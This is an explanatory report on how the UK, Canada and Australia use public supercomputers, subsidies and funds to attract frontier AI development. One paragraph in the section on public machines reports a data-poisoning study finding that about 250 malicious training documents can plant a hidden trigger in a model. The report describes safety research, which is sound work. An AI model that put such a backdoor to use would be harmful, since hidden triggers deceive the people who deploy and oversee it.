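# How the UK, Canada and Australia try to attract and keep frontier AI development

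## Why location matters and how the three strategies developed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American, do most of this work. The UK, Canada and Australia are close security allies of the United States and of each other, but none of them has a company on the scale of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their governments have responded with public supercomputers, subsidies, planning reforms, visas, investment funds and agreements with American firms. Some of these measures aim to bring frontier work into the country, while others aim to stop researchers and companies from leaving.

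### What it takes to build a frontier model

A developer first gathers training data, which includes text, computer code, images and, increasingly, material produced by other models. Researchers design the model and run small experiments to find out which design is worth the expense. Tens of thousands of specialised chips then work together for weeks or months to train the model, adjusting the billions of numbers (the weights) that make it up. Once the model is finished, more chips run it for users, which engineers call inference. The processing power used for training and inference is called compute.

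Compute needs a great deal of electricity. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) includes an estimate that the country's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Compute also needs capital that few governments can match. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon told the House of Lords after the change of government in July 2026 that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year. He put the UK's spending at roughly 0.3 per cent of that, which works out at about £1.5 billion.

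Some of what frontier AI depends on comes from outside the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did much of the founding work of modern AI at Canadian universities, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. The American advantage lies in having the customers, investors and big cloud companies in one place. Revenue from customers pays for chips, and the chips attract researchers who want to run large experiments. The better models that result bring in more customers and investors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also own data centres and hold stakes in AI developers, so a start-up can get money and compute from the same firm.

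The Canadian government concedes that it has often been "rational" for Canadian firms to move operations to the United States for customers and capital, and it reports that nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered abroad. BetaKit's *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?* (2026) argues that foreign companies, mostly large American ones, took much of the private capital, customers and revenue from AI, a field that Canadians had pioneered.

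Electricity does less than the other ingredients to keep development in America. Researchers can control a training run remotely, and it need not be near the model's users, so a developer can put it wherever there is land and power. This gives countries with spare power something to bargain with. Data also crosses borders easily, although a company may be sued in one country for copying that another permits.

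### Five things a government may want to keep

Keeping AI in the country can mean at least five different things, though politicians often talk about it as one. A policy that secures one of them may do nothing for the others.

- Researchers know how to design and train the models. They also teach, advise governments and start companies, and they can leave at a few months' notice.
- Company ownership settles who collects the profits and who decides where to expand. It also settles which government has the strongest legal hold over the firm.
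- Training runs on home soil put the making of a model, and at first the finished weights, within reach of domestic law. They employ few people.
- Hardware means the chips and the data centres around them. A country can have plenty of it and still do no frontier development, because the machines may spend their time on inference for customers abroad.
- Government access and influence covers the ability to test models before release, to use them in public services and defence, to go on using them when relations with the supplier's government turn bad, and to affect how developers handle safety.

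Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a country hosting a lab's researchers without controlling the lab or where it trains its models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its headquarters and a large part of its research staff are still in London, but Google, based in Mountain View, California, receives the profits and makes the final decisions. DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's chips in Google's data centres, and Google chooses the sites. British ministers could offer land, power or a friendlier copyright law to get the next Gemini trained in Britain, but they could not order Google to train it there.

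The UK gained access and influence in a different way, through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The institute had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, according to the progress update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK's technology ministry until July 2026. The developers that let the institute test their models include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American-owned and based in the US. They cooperate voluntarily, and the institute's expertise seems to have mattered more than location.

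Canada has data centres, but its government describes the AI data centre and cloud services on offer there as largely foreign-owned and foreign-controlled. This is why "sovereign compute", meaning compute under national control, has become a popular phrase. Some governments use it to mean that the machines are on national soil, others that their owners are national, and others that only national law applies. The Canadian government wants infrastructure that is under Canadian control and Canadian law, and that no foreign government could restrict or withdraw. The British aim is looser. In a statement to the Lords in June 2026, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), the government ruled out both replacing foreign cloud providers and total self-sufficiency. It wanted less dependence and a stake in the industry.

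### Why governments want them, and what each had to begin with

Ministers give four main reasons: growth, security, continuity of access and a say over safety. They attach the largest figures to growth, but it is probably the weakest argument for hosting frontier development itself. The Canadian government hopes for a 3 per cent rise in GDP and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031, but it expects these gains to come largely from businesses using AI. It wants the share of businesses that do so to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. But a Canadian manufacturer can use an American model for this, in which case Canada loses the profit on the model, the tax on that profit and the firms that might have grown up around the developer. DSIT makes a narrower claim for the UK, that national compute capacity will shape where research happens and where fast-growing firms locate.

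Security and continuity of access are better reasons to care about location. In his June 2026 speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Mark Carney said that AI, like payment systems and supply chains, "could be weaponised against us". His government worries most about using foreign models in defence and other sensitive state work, where a supplier's government could use that dependence as leverage. The loss of access to an American model that same month made the worry less hypothetical. British ministers had been coming to a similar view. According to DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, warned that if the country did not help shape how AI developed, it would be "left at its mercy". In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country must not rely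 entirely on technology built overseas.

Narayan's remark comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which also shows how far the UK is from that goal. The government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting it with model credits worth up to £200 million.

The hope for safety is that a country with some standing in the field can influence how companies test and release their models. In March 2026, Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, argued against leaving the technology to countries "whose values may differ to ours" (Learmouth, 2026, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*). Britain's record suggests that a government can gain at least some of this influence without owning a developer.

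The three countries started from different positions. The UK had DeepMind's staff, strong universities and, from 2023, the best-known safety institute, but it had little public compute and no large British-owned frontier developer. Canada had a comparable research base, an electricity supply that is more than 83 per cent renewable or low-emission, and Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019 that builds language models for businesses and governments. Carney said that Canada was one of only four countries with a large language model, which is wrong by any ordinary count, since developers in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, among others, have trained their own. The Canadian government also calls Cohere a frontier company, which is generous because Cohere sells secure business tools and does not compete to build the most capable general model. Still, Canada has a domestic model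 developer to protect. Its weaknesses are that compute under Canadian control is still "nascent", as the government puts it, and that the grid has limited power to spare for large data centres.

Australia began with land, sun, wind and a growing data centre industry but no frontier developer, so hardware was the obvious thing to pursue.

### The UK: from a safety summit to a national investor

The UK published its National AI Strategy in September 2021 as a ten-year plan, overseen by a small unit called the Office for Artificial Intelligence. The unit's mission, according to its *About us* page, was to drive "responsible and innovative uptake", so it dealt more with the use of AI than with where it was built. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the testing body that became the AI Security Institute. Of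 the five things, the summit and the testing body were a bid for access and influence.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 turned to building AI capacity. In January 2025 DSIT published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called them "unapologetic in their ambition" in the foreword. The plan covered compute, data, skills and AI in public services, and it led to the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. Little more than two years after the summit, MLex, a regulatory news service, observed that the government was now more focused on national capability than on preventing risks.

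In January 2026 the government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions. This is its own tally, and it counts government actions rather than their effects. DSIT listed designating five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier planning and access to power, among the year's results. In the same update, it listed taking those zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The rest went to other departments, including an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

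This has caused some confusion over who runs Sovereign AI, which is formally assigned to BIST. The minister Ruth Anderson told the Lords that the unit was moving to the business department, as Computer Weekly reported, and the official page *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists Sovereign AI in his BIST portfolio, along with Growth Zones and the AI Research Resource, the UK's group of public AI supercomputers. But the Cabinet Office and BIST jointly issued *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* in August. In December the programme's first procurement contracts appeared in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), which names the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence as co-publishers but not BIST, so readers could reasonably think the Cabinet Office had taken over the programme. Narayan has been a minister in both departments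 since 20 July 2026, which probably explains why the Cabinet Office is named on both announcements.

BIST holds the money for companies and hardware, the Cabinet Office is responsible for strategy and safety testing, and one minister links the two. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office directs the overall strategy. Its chair, former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It is too early to judge whether the new arrangement works better than DSIT did. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models by his estimate.

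### Canada and Australia

Canada acted first, with its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017. The strategy gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, to hire and keep academics and to support three institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. It focused on researchers and left open where the companies they founded would be based. In April 2024 Justin Trudeau's government extended support to compute, which received C$2 billion of a new C$2.4 billion package.

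Carney launched the current strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Evan Solomon is the responsible minister, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada is the lead department. The AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* treats it as building on the 2017 strategy, whose institutes it keeps, while moving the focus away from research and talent. The new strategy's "build-partner-buy" rule for infrastructure is to build at home where possible, then work with allies, and buy foreign products last. The strategy also includes a fund that can take equity stakes in Canadian AI firms. The UK had taken a similar step a few months earlier, and both governments had supported researchers for years before turning to company ownership.

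Australia started later and has spent less than the UK and Canada. In December 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the government's National AI Plan, which aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. An Office of AI followed in July 2026. Australia's main offer to frontier developers is a place to put data centres.

### New money and old money

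Governments often announce the same money more than once, which makes the headline figures hard to compare. In June 2025 Reeves allocated £2 billion to AI for the four years from 2026-27. Highways Magazine reported that the Treasury said this would cover university courses, fellowships, scholarships and public sector adoption, as well as a 20-fold expansion of the AI Research Resource. By January 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was describing £2 billion as a commitment to expand compute, although only part of the original sum was for that purpose.

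The government has announced the £500 million for Sovereign AI more than once. DSIT's January 2026 update listed it as "up to £500 million", Reeves announced a £500 million commitment to AI start-ups in March, and the government launched the programme with the same figure in April, in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. DSIT's update also lists £240 million for the AI Security Institute. It does not clearly separate these sums from the £2 billion, so adding all three together risks counting some of the money twice.

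The UK's October 2026 Budget included more than £700 million in new money for AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*. About a quarter of that goes to the two items most directly relevant to frontier development, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. HM Treasury describes both as additional to earlier funding. Another £295 million goes to biosecurity and cyber defence.

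The usual figure for Canada is C$2.3 billion, as in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026). Observers disagree over how new it is. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) calls it new spending, while Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes a mix of new and already announced measures. Separating new money from new programmes resolves much of the disagreement. The Logic reports that much of the funding will flow through existing federal schemes. The largest item, C$700 million to help smaller firms pay for compute, tops up an existing scheme, as do C$500 million for regional AI programmes and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will buy the equity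 stakes, is new.

The Canadian strategy also relies on earlier commitments: more than C$2 billion for compute, C$1.7 billion for attracting talent and C$1.75 billion to stimulate venture capital. These total more than twice the strategy's new funding, but the talent and venture capital programmes are not only for AI.

Australia's plan contained very little new funding. It cited more than A$460 million that the government had already committed or made available, and the A$29.9 million for a new AI Safety Institute had been public for about a week.

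| | Main aims | Responsible body in late 2026 | New money in the latest package | Earlier money, announced again | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Growth, less dependence on foreign technology, a stake in AI companies, leadership in safety testing | Cabinet Office (strategy, safety institute); BIST (Sovereign AI, supercomputers, Growth Zones) | More than £700 million, including £120 million for the safety institute and £60 million for Sovereign AI | £2 billion for the action plan; up to £500 million for Sovereign AI; £240 million for the safety institute (may overlap) | Koopman; HM Treasury; DSIT |
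| Canada | Wider use of AI, public trust, sovereign infrastructure, Canadian-owned companies | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, under the AI minister | About C$2.3 billion, much of it through existing programmes | More than C$2 billion for compute; C$1.7 billion for talent; C$1.75 billion for venture capital | BetaKit; Government of Canada |
| Australia | Economic opportunity, shared benefits, public safety | Department of Industry, Science and Resources; Office of AI since July 2026 | Almost none in the plan itself | More than A$460 million in existing AI funding; A$29.9 million for the safety institute | National AI Plan |

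### Additionality

Even new money may change nothing. Suppose a government puts £10 million into a start-up that private investors were about to fund on the same terms. The company grows, stays in the country and appears in the minister's speech, and the policy has achieved nothing that would not have happened anyway. Economists call the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy its additionality:

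additionality = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

Evaluators can observe the first term, but the second is a counterfactual that they have to estimate. They can do this, for instance, by looking at similar firms that applied for support and narrowly missed it.

Economists usually make three deductions from the gross figure. Deadweight is what would have happened anyway. Displacement is activity that the policy moved from elsewhere in the country, such as a data centre built in one region when the developer had planned it for another. Leakage is benefit that goes outside the group the policy was meant to help, such as profit on subsidised research that goes to a foreign parent company. As a hypothetical example, if a company builds 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a special zone and would otherwise have built 70 megawatts elsewhere in the same country, the zone's additionality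 is 30 megawatts.

If those 30 megawatts would otherwise have gone to Canada, an ally, the UK has gained something but the two countries together have gained nothing.

Official figures are mostly gross. DSIT credits the five Growth Zones with generating £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs, without deducting data centres that companies would have built in Britain anyway. In a written answer of May 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) committed to assessing the government's investment fund for value for money by monitoring it against its strategic objectives. A fund can meet its objectives by backing companies that would have succeeded without it, so the assessment depends heavily on what the evaluators compare the fund with.

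The Canadian growth target has the same difficulty. The government expects AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts", which compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6 per cent over five years. The target for 2031 is a 3 per cent gain in GDP from labour productivity, well inside the range the government expects without the strategy. Carney called the gain "additional", so he may mean 3 per cent on top of the baseline. But the baseline range is so wide that the GDP figures for 2031 will not be enough to tell whether the strategy added anything.

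## Publicly owned supercomputers

The simplest way for a government to provide compute is to buy a supercomputer, usually housed at a university, and give away time on it to people who work in the country. Time is measured in GPU hours (one AI chip used for one hour), and a panel of reviewers decides who gets it. Ministers hope the recipients will stay because they can now do work at home that would otherwise have required a job at an American company.

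Anyone can check that the government bought the chips and that the panel awarded the hours, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone stayed in the country because of them. Researchers use these machines over the internet, so they don't need to live near the hardware in Bristol or Toronto. Their reason to stay is the rule that only people and firms in the country may apply. Someone who leaves loses the free hours, but would get far more compute at a frontier developer than a panel would ever award. The offer therefore probably matters most to academics, doctoral students and founders who have not yet raised much money.

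### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Rishi Sunak's government set aside £300 million for the resource in November 2023, including £225 million for Isambard-AI, and the AIRR opened in July 2025. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) gave chip counts for three dates. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn's early users had around 400 Intel chips. By July 2025 Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had about 1,024 Intel ones. Neither number had changed by April 2026, so the AIRR did not grow in its first nine months.

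The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from DSIT and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, put the AIRR's capacity at 21 "AI exaflops". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and "AI" means that the figure counts fast, low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for neural networks. Divided among Isambard-AI's chips, 21 exaflops is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second each, about four times the chip's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have mostly used for training. Isambard-AI reaches only about 0.2 exaflops on the high-precision test used to rank the world's supercomputers.

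Access to the AI Research Resource is free to British researchers, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. The government opened it in stages, according to the update history of its *AI Research Resource* (2025) page. A route for innovators followed the launch in November 2025. A general call for AI projects opened in June 2026 and closed by mid-July. It used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. DSIT and UKRI also promised guaranteed time to the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit.

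Dawn had supported more than 350 projects by January 2026, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). One group was working out which parts of a tumour a personalised cancer vaccine should target, and others were modelling the environment. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) gives the best account of who uses Isambard-AI, though its tone is enthusiastic because Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Users include Prima Mente, a start-up building biological models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and Doubleword, which uses the chips to run models rather than to train them.

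Demand far exceeds supply. In three months, more than 200 start-ups applied for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran continuously, so meeting these requests would take the whole machine nearly 17 months, with no academic use. Some of this demand would disappear if applicants had to pay, since requesting free hours takes little effort. The government responded by doubling the allocation for start-ups in the Sovereign AI portfolio, which leaves fewer hours for other users unless new machines supply the extra hours.

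None of this shows that the AIRR has kept anyone in the country. The count of 350 projects measures use, and many of the scientists involved hold university posts that they were unlikely to leave over a shortage of chips. Panels score the applications, so evaluators could easily compare applicants who narrowly won access with those who narrowly missed out, and see where both groups were working two years later. The government does not appear to have published such a study, and the AIRR has been open for less than 18 months.

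### What a public machine can train

A rough calculation shows how far these machines are from the frontier. The number of operations in a training run is

operations = GPU hours × 3,600 seconds × speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer actually gets, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Take a generous grant of one million GPU hours, on chips that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40 per cent utilisation:

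1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

If the government gave one team all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips for 90 days, the team would have about 11.8 million GPU hours, enough for roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers rarely disclose these figures, but the leading training runs of 2026 were probably larger, so comparing the public supercomputers with Grok 4 probably understates how far they are from the frontier.

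| Training run | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of one million GPU hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 (2023), Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| The whole AIRR for 90 days at its 2030 target | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 68% |
| Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do Grok 4's training. Even the AIRR planned for 2030 could not finish it in 90 days, and the table's figure for the AIRR assumes that machines in different cities could work efficiently as one, which they could not. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as some developers now do, could roughly double the totals for the public machines, but this would not change the comparison much.

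Much useful AI work needs far less computing power than frontier development. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia chips of the same generation as Isambard-AI's. Isambard-AI could supply that many hours in about three weeks. A British team could therefore train a capable general model on a public machine, if the government gave it priority over all other users and the team already knew how. DeepSeek's figure excludes the small experiments and failed attempts from which its researchers learned.

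Safety research takes even less computing power. Hazell reports that the AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI for a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The researchers found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that the number was not noticeably higher for larger models. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). Training it took about 2 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, or 14,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI. A public machine suits this sort of question because researchers can train dozens of small models from scratch and vary one thing at a time. They still need the developers' cooperation to study the strongest models.

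Hazell also argues for public compute on grounds of sovereignty. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers after a US export order, which Hazell calls "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". Isambard-AI could not have trained a replacement for either model, but it could have run an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. The best of these are only some months behind the frontier. This would be a fallback for a few priority users, such as hospitals or government departments, but 5,448 chips could not serve the whole economy. Isambard-AI's chips, like Dawn's, are also American, so both machines depend on the United States for spare parts and upgrades.

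### The expansion to 2030

DSIT and UKRI plan to increase the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaflops, at a cost of more than £1 billion. In their July 2025 roadmap, they acknowledged that researchers routinely wanted more time than Britain's public machines could offer, so some went elsewhere and others scaled down their ambitions. They also expected most existing research systems to reach the end of their lives within 18 months of publication.

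The twentyfold expansion would bring the AIRR to 420 AI exaflops, equivalent to about 109,000 chips of the kind in Isambard-AI. In 2024, xAI had 100,000 comparable chips running at a single site in Memphis. DSIT and UKRI expected demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, so by their forecast the AIRR will fall much further behind.

The first addition was a £36 million upgrade at Cambridge, which the government announced in January 2026 with a promise of six times the power as early as that spring. The university launched the new system, called Zenith, in June. Dell built it with AMD chips, so the AIRR no longer relies only on Nvidia and Intel. Narayan said that the investment gave British innovators "the tools to compete with the biggest players". That is true of a small drug discovery company with a clever model of proteins, but not of anyone trying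 to build a general model to rival Gemini or Claude.

The government also intends to rent computing capacity. A notice on Find a Tender, the official procurement site, describes a cloud contract worth up to £250 million over up to four years, which would let AIRR users draw on extra chips when they need them. Rented capacity can be available sooner than capacity in a new building, and the supplier bears the risk of the chips becoming obsolete, but the government owns none of the hardware when the contract ends.

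DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which Liz Kendall launched in June, includes the largest addition, £750 million for a new AIRR machine that will combine several types of chip and is due in 2030. The UK government wants public services to use it as well as researchers and start-ups. The money is probably part of the more than £1 billion in the roadmap, since both are for expanding the AIRR by 2030, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

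DSIT reserved £400 million of the £750 million for specialised chips, and it hopes British companies will supply many of them. The first £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is ready so that the maker is sure of a customer. DSIT planned to award this money in the summer of 2026, but the government awarded the contracts in December. They were worth £146.8 million and went to three British firms, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). Lumai's processors calculate with light instead of electrons.

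Of the £750 million, £150 million is for inference chips, which won't help with training runs. The chips may still be an excellent purchase, because inference takes up a growing share of AI computing and a new chip company has a better chance there than against Nvidia in training. The supercomputer is as much an attempt to build up British chip companies as a resource for British AI developers, and it should get more credit for supporting British hardware and company ownership than for bringing frontier training to the UK.

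Critics have mostly complained about time and scale. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware* pointed out that the supercomputer was four years away, a long time in this field. At London Tech Week, where Kendall launched the plan, Narayan argued that sovereignty requires enough leverage for the country to make its own choices, not ownership of every layer of the technology. Matt Harris of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied Isambard-AI, said at the same event that Britain could not outspend the big American cloud companies but could "out-strategise" them. Kendall was bolder about chips, calling it "a race Britain can win" (Koopman, 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*).

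Narayan's argument is a fair answer to concerns about scale, because the government does not need to match xAI chip for chip if its aim is leverage. But it answers concerns about delay poorly. A specialised chip gives a country leverage only while others want it, and nobody knows which chips they will want in 2030.

### Edinburgh, the other £750 million machine

The government is also spending up to £750 million on a national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. This machine is not part of the AIRR and has a different purpose, though the identical figure has caused much confusion. It replaces ARCHER2, which scientists use mainly for simulation. UKRI will own it, and EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, will run it.

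According to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), the new machine will perform at least one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, about fifty times as many as ARCHER2. This figure is not comparable with the AIRR's 21 exaflops because it refers to the high-precision arithmetic needed to simulate weather or aircraft engines. By that standard, the Edinburgh machine will be about five times as fast as Isambard-AI. It will also run AI work, but engineers and climate scientists will have a strong claim on its time.

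In 2023, Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site for an £800 million supercomputer. Labour dropped the project in August 2024, a month after taking office, along with £500 million promised to the AIRR, saying the Conservatives had never provided the money. Rachel Reeves revived it in June 2025 with slightly less funding, after what Universities Scotland called a year of lobbying by academics, industry leaders and public research bodies.

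Builders started work on the site in 2026 and completed the frame in September. In the centre's autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026), its director, Mark Parsons, wrote that EPCC expects the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. UKRI had planned a public tender for the hardware, with a budget of £300 million to £330 million. UKRI (2026) explained in a notice to suppliers that it abandoned the tender in July 2026 because it had decided that national security considerations exempted the contract from the usual procurement law. In the autumn, Parsons was still describing the procurement as unfinished.

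The cancellation caused harm beyond the ten-month delay before the project was revived, because researchers deciding in late 2024 whether to build a career in Britain had just watched a new government cancel the country's most important computing project. DSIT and UKRI now promise stable multi-year funding and regular replacement of old machines. That is the right response, but they made the promise less than a year after the cancellation.

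Unlike the AIRR, Edinburgh's supercomputer has a predecessor, ARCHER2, whose benefits have been evaluated. EPCC cites an independent report that credits ARCHER2 with £8 of benefit for every £1 invested, or more than £4.2 billion in total. These benefits come from research, for example on more efficient engines at Rolls-Royce. They are a good argument for public supercomputers in general but have almost no bearing on whether AI developers stay in the country.

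### Canada's planned machine

Canada is further behind, and its existing public machines serve general science. One of the most powerful, Trillium at the University of Toronto, helps researchers simulate oceans and model stars (Scott, 2026, *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada’s most powerful supercomputers*). In December 2024 the federal government announced plans to build a large AI supercomputer with part of the C$2 billion it had set aside for compute that April, The Logic reported. The plans also included C$300 million to help companies pay for compute in the meantime, through what became the Compute Access Fund.

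The government invited applications 16 months later, on 15 April 2026. The *Program guide* from ISED, the federal industry department, offers up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years to design, build and run the machine. This is roughly twice what Isambard-AI cost, but it also has to cover operating costs, and ISED warns that GPU prices have risen sharply.

Canada has not yet chosen a site or operator for its supercomputer. Applicants had until 1 June to propose both, and only a university or non-profit organisation could lead a bid, though companies could join as partners. In late October Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promised a decision "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). ISED wants the machine to provide significant service about 18 months after it signs an agreement with the winner. If it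 signs early in 2027, researchers could start work in the second half of 2028, nearly four years after the original announcement. The June 2026 AI strategy sets a later deadline of 2031.

ISED gives 60 per cent of the marks to technical execution, including how quickly a bidder can get chips running. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noticed that bidders had to give much more detail about the building than about the computer, and had only about 750 words to describe the whole system. The emphasis on the building may make sense, because a bidder that already has one with enough electricity can open years before one that does not, whereas anyone with the money can order the same chips. Still, so little detail about the computer seems odd for a machine of this cost.

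Canada is stricter than the UK about control. Canadian organisations must own the computers and storage or control them by contract, and bidders must show that no foreign party could cut off access on its own. ISED accepts that many of the components will be foreign. It also expects companies to use part of the machine and suggests charging them for private commercial work, with the income going towards maintenance and new chips. Start-ups pay nothing to use the UK's AIRR. Charging is less attractive to founders with no money, but it may discourage companies from asking for hours they do not need.

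In October 2026 Canada also joined EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme. Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. JUPITER is already running and is more than four times the size of Isambard-AI, so access to it may help Canadian researchers more than the national machine over the next two years. European institutions decide who gets the time, so Canada has no control over how it is allocated.

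### Australia's research machines

Australia's two national research supercomputers are Gadi, at the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) in Canberra, and Setonix, at the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Perth. Researchers across the country compete for time on them through a yearly merit scheme. Most of the work is general science. Climate and weather modelling take up much of Gadi's computing time, and Pawsey has long processed data from the radio telescopes in Western Australia.

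Both machines can train AI models, but neither was a large AI system even when new. The main GPU section of Gadi had 640 Nvidia chips of a type introduced in 2017, and Setonix has 768 more recent ones from AMD. Together they offer less than a tenth of Isambard-AI's capacity for AI training. An Australian academic can use them to adapt an existing model or train a small one. A team that wanted the million GPU hours in the calculation above would need every GPU on both machines for about a month, and would get much less computing from each hour.

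Australia's federal government has no equivalent of the UK's AIRR or Canada's programme, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 did not create one. The most ambitious recent project came from Monash University in Melbourne, which in 2025 announced its own A$60 million AI supercomputer, in partnership with Nvidia, Dell and the data centre company CDC.

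## Paying for and guaranteeing commercial computing

Governments can also help companies get compute without owning any machines themselves. They can refund part of a firm's cloud bill, or promise to cover losses if a new data centre fails to find enough customers, which makes banks more willing to lend to it. Both methods cost less upfront than a supercomputer, but much of the money goes to the data centre's owner, often an American company.

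Canada uses the first method and is designing the second. In December 2024 the federal government divided its C$2 billion for compute into three parts (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). Public machines would get up to C$1 billion, private data centres up to C$700 million, and the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller firms pay for cloud computing, up to C$300 million. The June 2026 strategy brought the fund to C$1 billion by adding C$700 million, which is separate from the C$700 million for data centres.

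### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

The fund is open to Canadian-incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees that are developing AI products. They must have revenue or have raised a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capitalists. They also need a plan for selling the product and a contract with a cloud provider, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). The compute for a project must cost between C$100,000 and C$5 million.

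ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page describes how the first round worked. A company sent in a short statement of interest, and officials replied within five business days. If eligible, the company filed a full application with a budget and a commercial plan. ISED then compared the applications on market potential, finances and benefits to Canada, with help from outside AI experts. It also tried to spread the money across regions and types of firm.

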